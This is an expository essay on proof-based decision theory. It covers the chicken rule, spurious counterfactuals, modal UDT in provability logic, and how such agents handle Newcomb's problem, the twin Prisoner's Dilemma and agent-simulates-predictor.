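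A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* raised a similar case, in which the agent first watches a copy of itself choose in exactly the same situation. The copy's choice does not prove that the agent will choose the same way. The agent's code refers to S, so adding the copy's choice to S makes the agent a different program from the copy, and it may choose differently.

The rule is also risky for a reasoner whose axioms might be wrong. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* includes a joking version for people: anyone who concludes that they definitely won't do something must do it immediately. The post advises readers to settle on a set of acceptable options first, since otherwise someone who concludes that they would never scream as loudly as possible in public would have to do it. People easily reach such conclusions about themselves, while a sound S never proves one about its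 own agent.

Another reader proposed a gentler rule, under which the agent ignores any action that S refutes and takes the best of the others. This fails. If S proves "A()≠1", the agent ignores action 1, so "A()≠1" is true. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A()≠1". The same argument shows that S proves "A()≠2", so the agent ignores both actions and returns nothing. Nesov objected that under this proposal, S's proofs determine the agent's action without regard to what each action would achieve.

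### Would the agent delete the rule?

Benson-Tilsen also asks whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Deleting it can make the agent's choice depend on which utility it tests first, even though the rule never applies if S is sound and so can look like dead code. People who assume that S is sound can see from the theorem what the agent would lose. An agent that reasons only in S can't prove that S is sound, so it might not reach the same conclusion. Benson-Tilsen leaves the question open.

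There are also worlds in which keeping the rule leads to the wrong choice. Suppose that action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless S proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields 0. A sound S never refutes an action that the agent takes, so any program that returns 1 gets 10. But an agent with the chicken rule that checks action 1 first takes action 2, for the following reason:

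1. S can prove that if S is inconsistent, the rule makes the agent return 1 and U returns 0. So S can't prove "A()=1 implies U()=10" without also proving its own consistency.
2. The agent would choose action 1 in step 3 only after finding a proof of that statement. S can therefore prove that the agent takes action 1 only if the rule makes it do so.
3. In that case S has refuted action 1, so U returns 0. S thus proves "A()=1 implies U()=0".

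The agent compares 0 with 5 and takes action 2. Here the rule keeps S from proving that the agent won't take action 1, but the result is a misleading account of why the agent would take it. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem or the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because their payoffs don't depend on what S proves.

### Agents that use probabilities

Most realistic agents would work with probabilities instead of proofs. Such an agent can estimate the value of an action by calculating the expected utility given that it takes the action. If it is certain that it won't take the action, this calculation divides by a probability of zero, which is the probabilistic form of the problem with misleading proofs.

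The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that this may not achieve much. In a framework that Christiano and colleagues developed for assigning probabilities to logical statements, the rule might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a quantity greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. He sees this as a reason to develop a theory of *logical uncertainty*, which would describe how to reason without knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs.

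Occasional random choices would also keep every probability above zero, but they are not an easy substitute, because in Newcomb's problem they make taking both boxes look better. Suppose each of the two calls independently returns the agent's less usual action 1 percent of the time. If the agent usually takes both boxes, the opaque box contains 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 on average, whatever the second call returns. One box is therefore worth 10,000 and both boxes are worth 11,000. If the agent usually takes one box, the figures are 990,000 and 991,000. The difference is 1,000 in either case, as in the dominance argument.

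The calculation favours taking one box if the two calls always deviate together. That requires correlated randomness, which Slepnev considered too strong an assumption, whereas the chicken rule requires no randomness.

### Two players that check their actions in different orders

Slepnev's post doesn't specify the order in which step 1 checks the actions. For a single agent with a sound S, the order makes no difference on the standard tests, because none of the checks succeeds. In March 2013, a LessWrong contributor argued that the order can matter when two such agents meet.

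Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 both follow Slepnev's three steps, using PA as their S. The players are identical except that player A checks D first and player B checks C first. The argument then runs as follows.

1. PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, the rule makes A return D and B return C. A's payoff is then 3 and B's is 0.
2. PA therefore can't prove that A's defection yields 1. Otherwise it could prove that if PA is inconsistent, A's payoff is both 1 and 3, and hence that PA is consistent. The only utility that PA might prove for A's defection is 3. Likewise, the only one it might prove for B's cooperation is 0.
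3. B never cooperates, because any utility it could find for defecting is 1 or 3, which beats 0.
4. If A found a utility for both actions, it would compare 3 for defecting with 0 or 2 for cooperating, and defect. Since PA is sound, A would really get 3, so B would have cooperated. This contradicts line 3, so A must lack a proof for one of its actions and break down.

B also fails. If it found both utilities, it would defect and receive 1 or 3, but U has no payoff to return when A returns nothing.

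The argument is correct, and it shows that even a small difference between two players can make the result fail. The contributor also concluded more broadly that, for whichever action an agent checks first, PA can prove only the utility the agent would get if PA were inconsistent. He saw this as a huge problem for the whole approach.

For the two standard tests, however, this restriction does no harm. If the agent in Newcomb's problem checks action 1 first, an inconsistent PA would make it take one box, and U would return 1,000,000, as in the natural statement. If exact copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma check D first, an inconsistent PA would make both defect, and each would get 1, as in the natural statement. The restriction does harm only if PA's inconsistency would affect the payoff other than through the agent's own action.

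One reply was to search all theorems of PA and take the first action refuted, so that the programmer needn't put the actions in order. Two agents might still search the theorems in different orders. To cooperate, they would need PA to prove that if their searches ever found refutations, both agents would take the same action.

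## Both problems in the logic of provability

The agent with the chicken rule needs an oracle, and the proof that it succeeds takes two lemmas. Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma are simple enough for a shorter method. We can write the agent's choice as a single formula about what PA proves, then fill in a small table to find out whether the formula is true. Both problems lead to the same formula.

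### A box for "PA proves"

*Gödel-Löb logic*, or GL, is ordinary propositional logic with one extra symbol, the box □, which means "PA proves". Boxes can be nested, so □□X means that PA proves that PA proves X. The symbol ¬ means "not", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, and □□⊥ means that PA proves its own inconsistency.

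The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives two axioms about the box:

- □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). If PA proves "X implies Y" and also proves X, then it proves Y.
- □(□X → X) → □X. This is Löb's theorem written as a formula.

GL also has the rule that if X is a theorem, so is □X. The second axiom first appeared in 1963, in a paper on the logical basis of ethics that didn't mention arithmetic.

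Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that these axioms are enough. GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every statement obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical statements. This is useful because a program can decide what GL proves, while no program can decide in general what PA proves. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, though the running time may grow much faster. *A primer on provability logic* says this sounds "pretty bad", but suggests that the interesting formulas may be short enough for it not to matter.

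Barasz and colleagues use GL to study players that prove things about their opponents. A program that computes what two such players do was fast enough to check the examples in their paper. Two researchers later extended the program to agents like the ones below. Its output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked the proof, they found a mistake.

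### Formulas that refer to their own provability

When an agent searches for proofs about itself, its action depends on what PA proves about that action. In GL, this dependence becomes an equivalence with the same letter on both sides, such as p ↔ ¬□p, which means that p is true if and only if PA does not prove p.

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that such an equation has a solution whenever every p on the right-hand side is inside a box. The solution is a formula without p, and GL proves that any two solutions are equivalent. For p ↔ ¬□p the solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. The theorem doesn't apply to p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution.

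Agents that act on proofs satisfy the condition automatically. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains that a world program can run the agent, so the agent's action may appear outside a box in the world's formula. The agent can only look for proofs about the world, not run it, so everything in the agent's formula is inside a box.

An equation with no letters other than p can be solved by hand, working through levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. □X is true at a level if X is true at every lower level. There is nothing below level 0, so every formula that starts with a box is true there. The value of p at any level depends only on lower levels, so the self-reference is not circular. As the levels increase, a boxed formula can change from true to false but never back, so all the values settle after a few steps.

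If PA is sound, the settled value is the actual truth value. PA proves a formula if and only if the formula is true at every level, including the lowest ones, which describe possibilities that PA cannot rule out. At level 0, PA is inconsistent. At level 1, it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, and from level 2 on, it does not prove its own inconsistency.

Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, begin with an agent that is offered chocolate. Let A be the sentence "the agent says yes" and U "the agent gets chocolate". The agent gets chocolate exactly if it says yes, so U ↔ A. It says yes exactly if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate, so A ↔ □(A → U). Replacing U with A turns the right-hand side into □(A → A), which is true because PA proves A → A. The agent therefore says yes and gets the chocolate.

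Now suppose that only *no* brings chocolate, so that U ↔ ¬A. The agent's equation becomes A ↔ □(A → ¬A), which simplifies to A ↔ □¬A. At level 0 the box is true, so A is true. At every level from 1 up, the box is false because A is true at level 0, so A is false. The agent says no and gets the chocolate again, as long as PA is consistent.

One can derive the same kind of equation from a program that uses an oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic* does this for a world that returns 10 after one action and 5 after the other, and gets the first pair of chocolate equations. All solutions are provably equivalent, so solving the equation also tells us what the program does.

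### Newcomb's problem in four equations

Slepnev treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. A is now the sentence "the agent takes one box" instead of a program, and there are three more sentences:

- P: the predictor forecast that the agent would take one box.
- B1: the agent gets the 1,000 in box 1.
- B2: the agent gets the 1,000,000 in box 2.

Three of the equations describe the world:

- P ↔ A. The forecast is one box exactly if the agent takes one box.
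- B1 ↔ ¬A. The agent gets the thousand exactly if it takes both boxes.
- B2 ↔ P. The agent gets the million exactly if the forecast is one box.

The fourth equation describes the agent, which goes through the outcomes from best to worst, starting with both amounts, then the million alone, then the thousand alone. For each outcome, it checks whether PA proves that taking one box leads to it, then whether PA proves that taking both boxes does. It takes the first action for which there is such a proof.

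The world's equations simplify the checks. Since B1 is equivalent to ¬A and B2 to A, "the agent gets both amounts" is equivalent to "¬A and A", a contradiction. PA can therefore prove that one box leads to both amounts only if it can prove that the agent does not take one box. The first three checks become:

| Check | What it comes to | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Does PA prove that one box yields both amounts? | □¬A | Take one box |
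| Does PA prove that two boxes yield both amounts? | □A | Take both boxes |
| Does PA prove that one box yields only the million? | □(A → A), always true | Take one box |

The third check always succeeds, so the agent never gets any further. It takes one box if the first check succeeds, or if the second one fails:

A ↔ (□¬A or ¬□A)

In words, the agent takes one box exactly if PA proves that it doesn't, or PA does not prove that it does.

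### True, but not provable in PA

| Level | □¬A | □A | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 and above | false | false | true |

At level 0, □A and □¬A are both true, and A is true because □¬A is. At level 1, □A is true and □¬A is false because A is true at the only lower level, so A is false. At level 2, □A is false because A is false at level 1, so A is true. A remains true at all higher levels.

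A's truth value settles at true, so the agent takes one box and gets the million. But A is false at level 1, so PA doesn't prove it.

The result needs only one assumption, that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. One can see this without the table.

1. Suppose that PA proves A. PA can check that proof, so it also proves □A.
2. The equation for A allows only two reasons for taking one box, and PA has just ruled out ¬□A. So PA proves □¬A.
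3. If PA proves both A and ¬A, it is inconsistent. From □A and □¬A, PA therefore proves □⊥, its own inconsistency.
4. By assumption PA doesn't prove this, so it doesn't prove A. Then ¬□A is true, which makes A true.

The oracle agent with two actions needed this same condition to pass. Level 1 corresponds to the system that made that agent fail, PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". If we add to PA the true axiom that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, the stronger system proves A. Adding only the axiom that PA is consistent would not be enough, since PA is consistent at level 1 and A is still false there.

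### The same formula for the twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Let A now mean "the agent cooperates" and B mean "the other player cooperates". Both players run the same program, so B ↔ A. An agent that goes down the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 and checks cooperation before defection then makes these checks:

1. Does PA prove that cooperating yields 3? It never does, so this comes to □¬A. If the check succeeds, the agent cooperates.
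2. Does PA prove that defecting yields 3? That would require the other player to cooperate while the agent defects, which B ↔ A rules out, so the check comes to □A. If it succeeds, the agent defects.
3. Does PA prove that cooperating yields 2? Yes, since the copy cooperates whenever the agent does. The agent cooperates.

So A ↔ (□¬A or ¬□A), as before. The agent and its copy both cooperate and get 2 each, though PA can't prove that either will cooperate.

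In both problems, the agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to an outcome it can't have, which is 1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem and 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. PA can prove that an action leads there only by proving that the agent doesn't take that action, and the agent would respond by taking it. The agent therefore follows the chicken rule, even though the rule isn't written into its code. Benson-Tilsen gets the same effect by putting the highest utility first in every list. PA refutes neither action, so it proves only one outcome for each.

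If we leave the unreachable outcome out of Newcomb's problem, the agent first checks whether PA proves that taking one box yields the million. PA does prove this, so the agent takes one box, and PA can prove that it will. PA then also proves, for every outcome, that taking both boxes would yield it. These spurious proofs do no harm because the agent has already stopped searching. The order of the search, from best outcome to worst, also gives some protection, because if PA is sound, an agent that acts on a proof of an outcome gets that outcome.

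The order of the actions changes the formula but not the choice. Suppose the full search checks two boxes before one box for each outcome. It first checks whether PA proves that two boxes yield both amounts, which is equivalent to checking □A. If the check succeeds, the agent takes both boxes. If it fails, the agent finds the proof that one box yields the million before anything else can make it take both. So A ↔ ¬□A, which is Gödel's sentence again and has the solution ¬□⊥. An agent with this order takes one box as long as PA is consistent, so the assumption is slightly weaker.

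### Modal updateless decision theory

The same search works for any finite number of actions and outcomes. *Modal updateless decision theory*, or modal UDT, is the following procedure:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves that the action leads to the outcome:
            take the action
take a default action
```

"Modal" refers to the box, which logicians call a modal operator. For a world written in GL, the procedure becomes one formula per action, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees that the formulas for the agent and the world have a joint solution. Slepnev's original modal version first collects all provable pairs of an action and an outcome, then takes the action from the pair with the best outcome. The two versions differ only in how they handle ties and the default.

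The default action matters when the agent can't prove what any action leads to. Suppose that action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 0, but that the payoffs are swapped if PA proves its own inconsistency. An agent that checks action 1 first takes it at levels 0 and 3, where it pays 0 and 10 respectively, and takes action 2 at levels 1 and 2, where it pays 10 and 0 respectively. PA therefore can't prove an outcome for either action. From level 4 on, every check fails and the agent takes its default action, which may be the wrong one. The agent at least has no misleading evidence, and anyone who looks at what PA proves can see that it leaves both outcomes open.

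### When modal UDT does as well as possible

Modal UDT has a general guarantee, but it covers only *provably extensional* problems, meaning those for which GL proves that two agents that take the same action always get the same outcome. This formalizes fairness, the requirement that payoffs depend only on what the agent does. Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma qualify because their payoff rules contain no reference to what PA proves. If the agent's action appears only outside boxes, propositional logic is enough to prove that the problem is extensional.

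A short proof shows that for every provably extensional problem there is some true axiom such that, if modal UDT searches for proofs in PA plus that axiom, it gets the best outcome any agent can get.

1. In such a problem, each action really does lead to one outcome, whoever takes it. Take as the axiom a complete list of which action leads to which outcome.
2. Let the best attainable outcome be j, and let i be the first action that leads to it. With the new axiom, the agent can prove that i leads to j, so its search stops there at the latest.
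3. If the search stops earlier, the agent has found a proof that some other action leads to an outcome at least as good as j. The agent takes that action. The axioms are true, so the conclusion is true and the agent gets that outcome.
4. No agent can do better than j, so this outcome is j too.

In Newcomb's problem and the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, PA proves the list from the equations for the world, so the agent doesn't need the answer added as an axiom, which could look like cheating.

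*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* requires less than the full list. Modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory that GL can express, provided the agent's axioms prove which action the other theory takes in the problem and which outcome follows. According to a comment below the post, the programmer doesn't need a special axiom for each problem, because a consistency axiom of the form ¬□□…□⊥ is sufficient if it has enough boxes. This works because each additional box rules out one more of the lowest levels, and every formula without letters keeps the same truth value from some level upward. According to the comments, the result should also hold for the version with an explicit chicken rule.

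The number of boxes needed depends on the problem, and no single number is enough for every problem. For any version of modal UDT, a programmer can write an extensional world that defeats it. The world computes what that version would do there, pays 5 for the same action, and pays 10 for any other. For example, the version that uses plain PA and checks action 1 first can never get 10 in the world written to defeat it, so its first two checks reduce to □¬A and □A, where A means "it takes action 1". The third check, whether action 1 yields 5, always succeeds. So A ↔ (□¬A or ¬□A) again, and this version takes action 1 and gets 5.

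A program that always returns 2 gets 10 in this world. Modal UDT also gets 10 if it has the added axiom that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, because it can then prove which action the PA version takes. The guarantee is that for each fair world some version succeeds, which is much weaker than one version succeeding in all of them.

One might try to avoid the choice by letting the agent use stronger axioms as it goes along. In ordinary modal UDT, later searches can't assume that the systems used earlier are consistent, which causes trouble in some worlds. *Escalating* modal UDT therefore adds a consistency axiom with each search. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* reports that this makes the agent harder for a much stronger system to predict than one might expect. In worlds where such a system does predict the agent, a program that always takes the same action can do better than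 the agent.

### When the better action is punished for being provably not taken

In the most troubling case for modal UDT, the agent proves an outcome for every action and still chooses badly. This happens in the same world where the chicken-rule agent failed. Action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it yields 0.

Let modal UDT use PA and check action 1 first. Its choice at each level is as follows.

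| Level | Does PA prove that the agent won't take action 1? | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 2 | 5 |
| 2 and above | no | 2 | 5 |

At level 0 PA proves everything, including that action 1 yields 10, so the agent takes action 1. PA also proves at this level that the agent won't take action 1, so the payoff is 0. From level 1 on, PA no longer proves that action 1 yields 10, because action 1 yielded 0 at a lower level. The agent takes action 2 instead. At level 1 it does so because PA proves that action 2 yields 10, and at higher levels because PA proves that action 2 yields 5.

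The only level at which the agent takes action 1 is the one where PA is inconsistent, so PA proves that taking action 1 yields 0. This proof is not spurious in the usual sense, because PA does not prove that the agent won't take action 1. But it is misleading, because it only shows what action 1 would yield if the agent took it for a bizarre reason. In reality PA is consistent, so the agent turns down 10 to avoid a punishment that never applies.

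The agent can't detect the mistake by checking whether it has enough information. *Third-person counterfactuals* calls a pair of an agent and a world "fully informative" if PA proves that every action leads to some outcome, and shows that modal UDT is optimal in such cases, judged by the outcomes PA proves. The pair here is fully informative, because PA proves that action 1 leads to 0 and action 2 leads to 5, and proves no other outcome for either. Taking the 5 is therefore optimal by that standard. One sees the loss only by replacing the agent with a program that always returns 1, which gets 10.

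Searching for proofs in PA plus "PA is consistent" fixes this case, because the agent can then disregard level 0. The check for action 1 and 10 succeeds at every level, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. But the programmer of the world can then punish action 1 whenever this stronger system proves that the agent won't take it. The level method now gives action 1 at levels 0 and 1 and action 2 from level 2 on, so the agent gets 5 again.

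The problem is in fact fair. If PA is sound, every program that returns 1 gets 10, and every program that returns 2 gets 5.

However, PA can't prove that the problem is fair. Compare a program that always returns 1 with a program that uses an oracle to check whether PA is consistent and returns 1 exactly if it is. Both in fact return 1 and get 10. But PA can't rule out level 1, where PA is consistent and yet proves its own inconsistency. There both programs would still return 1, but PA would prove that the second doesn't, so the first would get 10 and the second 0. The problem is therefore not provably extensional, and the optimality result does not apply to it.

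## When the predictor is written as a different program

In every version of Newcomb's problem so far, the world program U has run the agent A and used its output as the forecast when filling the opaque box. A predictor could instead use a different program, such as A's code translated into another programming language, or a shorter calculation that gives the same answer. The forecast may still match A's choice, but this is no longer obvious from the text of U.

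### Nesov's three programs

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* writes the problem in three ways. In the versions below, `P` is the predictor's own program.

```
def U1():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if (A() == 2) else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if (A() == 2) else 0)

def U2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if (P() == 2) else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if (A() == 2) else 0)

def W(action):
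    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if (P() == 2) else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if (action == 2) else 0)

def U3():
    return W(A())
```

In `U1`, the predictor calls the agent itself. S can prove from the text alone that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

In `U2` the predictor calls P. Nesov stipulates that P is known to return the same output as A, though it need not resemble A otherwise. In the text of `U2`, the million depends on P and the extra thousand depends on A, so S also needs a proof of "A()=P()" to connect the two. With that proof, S can derive the same two conditional utility statements, and the agent again takes one box. Nesov calls such a pair of statements a *moral argument* for an action because proving them justifies the agent in taking it.

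In `U3` the world receives the agent's action as a parameter, which can lead the agent to treat the parameter as the only thing it controls. If it varies `action` while holding P fixed, taking both boxes looks better by 1,000. Nesov calls this mistake "explicit dependence bias". He proposes substituting A() for the parameter, ignoring where the pieces were joined, and working out every dependence again. Substituting the body of `W` into `U3` gives the text of `U2`, so the agent needs the same proof of "A()=P()" and then takes one box.

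### When S can prove that the outputs match

With the extra fact, the original derivation needs only one more step.

1. S proves "A()=P()".
2. Suppose that A()=1. Then P()=1, so `box2` is 1,000,000. The last line adds nothing, and U2 returns 1,000,000.
3. Suppose instead that A()=2. Then P()=2, so `box2` is 0. The last line adds 1,000, and U2 returns 1,000.

Line 1 can be easy to prove. If P is A's code under another name, the induction used for two runs of one program also works here. If P is `return 3 - (3 - A())`, one line of arithmetic is enough. S doesn't have to determine what A returns in either case.

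This matters for Slepnev's 2010 agent, whose run is too long to trace in a proof within the agent's length limit. The proof that the agent and a copy of it agree can still be short.

### Equal outputs without a proof

Suppose now that A and P return the same output but S has no proof of this. After supposing A()=1, S can replace the call to A in the last line, but it can't replace `P()`. It gets only these statements:

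- "A()=1 implies that U2() is 0 or 1,000,000."
- "A()=2 implies that U2() is 1,000 or 1,001,000."

Neither choice gives a single utility. If S can't work out P() separately, the 2010 agent finds nothing to put on its list and falls back on a default. If the default is one box, P also returns 1 and the agent gets the million by luck. An agent that looks for lower bounds instead can prove that one box gives at least 0 and both boxes give at least 1,000, so it takes both. P also returns 2, and U2 returns 1,000.

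An agent with a limit on proof length faces the same difficulty if a proof of "A()=P()" exists but is too long. Raising the limit might let the agent find that proof, but it might also let the agent calculate the forecast first. If S proves "P()=2", taking one box is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1,000. If S proves "P()=1", the values are 1,000,000 and 1,001,000. In either case, an agent that hasn't proved "A()=P()" finds that taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more.

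Even unlimited search does not always help. Let P return A's output if PA is consistent, and the other action if it is not. PA is consistent, as far as anyone knows, so the forecast is always right. But PA can't prove that the forecast is right, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. An agent that follows modal UDT in PA, checking one box before both boxes for each payoff, behaves as follows.

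| Level | PA consistent? | Agent takes | Forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | One box | Both boxes | 0 |
| 1 and above | yes | Both boxes | Both boxes | 1,000 |

The agent takes one box only at level 0, where the forecast is wrong. PA therefore proves that taking one box yields 0, and the agent gets only 1,000. A program that always returned 1 would get the million.

Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" to S solves this, since S can then prove "A()=P()". Having the agent check the action of taking both boxes before the action of taking one also works in this example. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would then take both boxes, so PA can prove that "A()=1" implies that PA is consistent and that P()=1. The agent only needs to be able to prove what P returns on the supposition that A returns a given action, not that the programs agree unconditionally.

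One reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* noticed that the method depends on a program's text as well as its result. An agent with limited resources may be able to prove something about one program but not about another, even if both would return the same value after each possible action. The reply accepted this. If an agent reasons from the definition of U, two definitions of the same number can lead it to different choices.

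### Replacing the visible calls

Replacing each call to the agent with a constant is a cruder method, but it works on `U1`, where both calls are visible. When a reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* suggested this, the reply pointed him to the program called `U2` above.

On `U2` the method finds only the call in the last line. Whatever P returns, replacing that call with 2 instead of 1 adds 1,000, so the method recommends both boxes. The same happens on `U3`, where the only visible call is inside `W(A())`. If P forecasts correctly, the agent gets 1,000 on both `U2` and `U3`.

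The method may also never finish. If P is a copy of an agent that uses the method, running `U2` means running P, and P must run `U2` to evaluate its own options.

Searching U for A's code instead of its name would find an exact copy of A, but not a different program that produces the same output.

### Maximising a function of the action

Another shortcut is to find a function F such that U()=F(A()), then choose the action for which F is highest. This looks like an ordinary decision problem, with an action going in and a utility coming out. But many functions satisfy the equation. Here are two for `U2`, given that A()=P():

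- F(a) is 1,000,000 if a=1, and 1,000 if a=2.
- G(a) is 0 if P()=2 and 1,000,000 otherwise, plus 1,000 if a=2.

F and G both give the value of U2() when a is the action that A returns. F is higher for one-boxing, while G is 1,000 higher for two-boxing whatever P returns. G is Nesov's `W` with the call to the predictor left inside it.

The equation U()=F(A()) restricts a function only at the action that A actually takes, so a function that assigned a billion to the other action would satisfy it too. Requiring a proof of the equation doesn't help, because S can prove U2()=G(A()) from the text alone, whereas for F it also needs "A()=P()". A programmer who preferred the function with the easier proof would therefore choose G.

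Maximising G misleads the agent because it means calculating G(2) without supposing that A()=2. If A returns 1, then P()=1 and G(2) is 1,001,000. The proof-searching agent instead evaluates G(2) under the supposition that A()=2, so P()=2 and G(2) is 1,000. F and G therefore lead to the same conditional utility statements.

One might rule out G by requiring the function to be a table of plain numbers, with no programs inside, but the repaired method is Slepnev's method in another notation and is open to the same spurious proofs. If A can return only 1 or 2, proving U()=F(A()) for a table with entries u₁ and u₂ is the same as proving both "A()=1 implies U()=u₁" and "A()=2 implies U()=u₂".

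### When the agent can simulate the predictor

More computing power doesn't always help an agent find the proof it needs. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which more power hurts the agent. He credited Wei Dai and others with earlier Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios that have the same difficulty. In Drescher's problem, called *agent simulates predictor*, the agent can run the predictor in full, but the predictor can't do the same and relies on a general understanding of how the agent reasons.

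The agent therefore works out the forecast, treats it as fixed, and finds that taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. The predictor can follow this argument for taking both boxes, even though it can't follow the agent's calculation, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

In his 2011 post *Example decision theory problem*, Slepnev turned this into a problem about proofs. The agent is his 2010 design with a proof-length limit of M. The predictor examines proofs only up to a much smaller length N, but it has an extra axiom that the agent's formal system is consistent. The predictor can reason as follows.

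1. The agent has enough time to work out how much money, X, is in the opaque box. It will therefore prove that one box yields X and that both boxes yield X + 1,000.
2. To take one box anyway, it would have to find another proof that one box yields more than X + 1,000.
3. If it then took one box, it would have proved two different utilities for an action it really takes, and its system would be inconsistent. The extra axiom excludes this.
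4. The agent will therefore take both boxes, so X is 0.

The agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. The forecast was correct, so A()=P(). Could the agent have rescued itself by proving this equality?

If an agent has the chicken rule and S is sound, S can't prove that the forecast matches the choice, however long the agent searches. P is an ordinary program that stops, so S can trace it and prove "P()=2". If S could also prove "A()=P()", it would prove "A()=2", but a sound S can't prove the action of an agent with this rule. This conflict doesn't arise in `U1`, because the forecast there is A's own output, which S can't calculate.

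### Stronger axioms or a longer search

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* distinguishes two kinds of strength: the axioms a program uses and the length of proof it can search for. It compares a case where the agent succeeds with one where it fails. One side searches all proofs in PA. The other searches only proofs up to length N, but in ZFC, which can prove that PA is sound.

| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
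|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to length N | One box | 1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length N | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | 1,000 |

In both cases the predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and leaves the box empty if it finds none. The agent searches from the highest payoff down, as modal UDT does.

Both results use the same lemma. Take a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that it stops within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that "the program returns 1" is equivalent to "PA proves that the program returns 1". The second statement implies the first because PA is sound, and the first implies the second because PA can prove the output by tracing the run. A commenter pointed out that writing out the trace takes more symbols than the post had assumed, but the argument still works because the search in PA has no limit.

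In the successful case, the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC can then prove that the agent takes one box exactly if PA proves that it does, which is also when the predictor fills the box. If N is large enough, the agent finds a proof of this within its limit. It can't prove that either action yields 1,001,000, so the first useful proof it finds shows that taking one box yields 1,000,000, and it takes one box. Because the agent's search is finite, PA can prove that it takes one box, so the predictor fills the box.

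In the other case, the lemma applies to the predictor:

1. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves this by tracing the predictor's search. The agent then proves that both boxes yield 1,001,000, and takes both.
2. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves this too. The agent proves that both boxes yield 1,000, finds nothing better, and takes both.
3. ZFC has short proofs of lines 1 and 2. The predictor therefore proves that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

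The agent with the unlimited search ends up with 999,000 less than the agent with the length limit. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* obtains the same success and failure with oracles, so the contrast doesn't depend on a length limit. A second-level oracle can answer questions about programs that themselves use a halting oracle, so one side can still deduce more than the other.

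An agent can also lack the time to prove the link between its action and the prediction. Suppose the predictor runs an ordinary agent for N steps and, if the agent hasn't finished by then, predicts that it will take both boxes. If N is a large random number, the text of U needs about log₂ N bits. Any proof about U must quote U, so it is at least that long. Searching through all strings of that length takes more than N steps, so the agent finishes too late. If N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of powers, an agent that acts as soon as it finds a suitable proof may finish in time.

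The less capable player can also have an advantage outside Newcomb's problem. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the total is at most 10. A human who has heard that the other player is a very good predictor writes 9. The other player foresees this and writes 1, the best reply. The human gets 9 dollars because the opponent can predict the choice and adapt to it.

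### Is it a proper test?

Readers of *Example decision theory problem* raised several objections. One thought the problem contradicted itself, because the forecast depends on the agent's choice when one analyses the predictor but not when one analyses the agent. Another said it was incomplete, because it didn't say what happens if the predictor finds no proof. The version in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* answers these two objections, because it specifies the missing case and the outcome follows from the definitions of the two programs.

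A reader raised a harder objection, arguing that the predictor's extra axiom gives it an unfair advantage. If the agent had a matching axiom about the predictor's consistency, both systems would be inconsistent, and if neither had one, the predictor couldn't prove what the agent would do. This is a reasonable objection to Slepnev's first version. But in the pair of cases above, the agent does well when it has the stronger axioms, so the comparison at least shows what the advantage consists of.

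Another reader wanted to separate a decision theory from the *strategy* it produces, which lists the decision to make after each observation, and to let the world, including the predictor, examine only the strategy. The predictor would then be given the finished choice, as in `U1`, and the difficulty would disappear. But this restriction rules out most of the realistic ways one program could predict another.

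The problem is also not fair in the strict sense. A weak predictor can prove that "return 1" returns 1, but it may find no such proof for a program that returns 1 after a very long calculation, in which case it leaves the box empty. Losing here is therefore weaker evidence against an agent than losing at `U1`.

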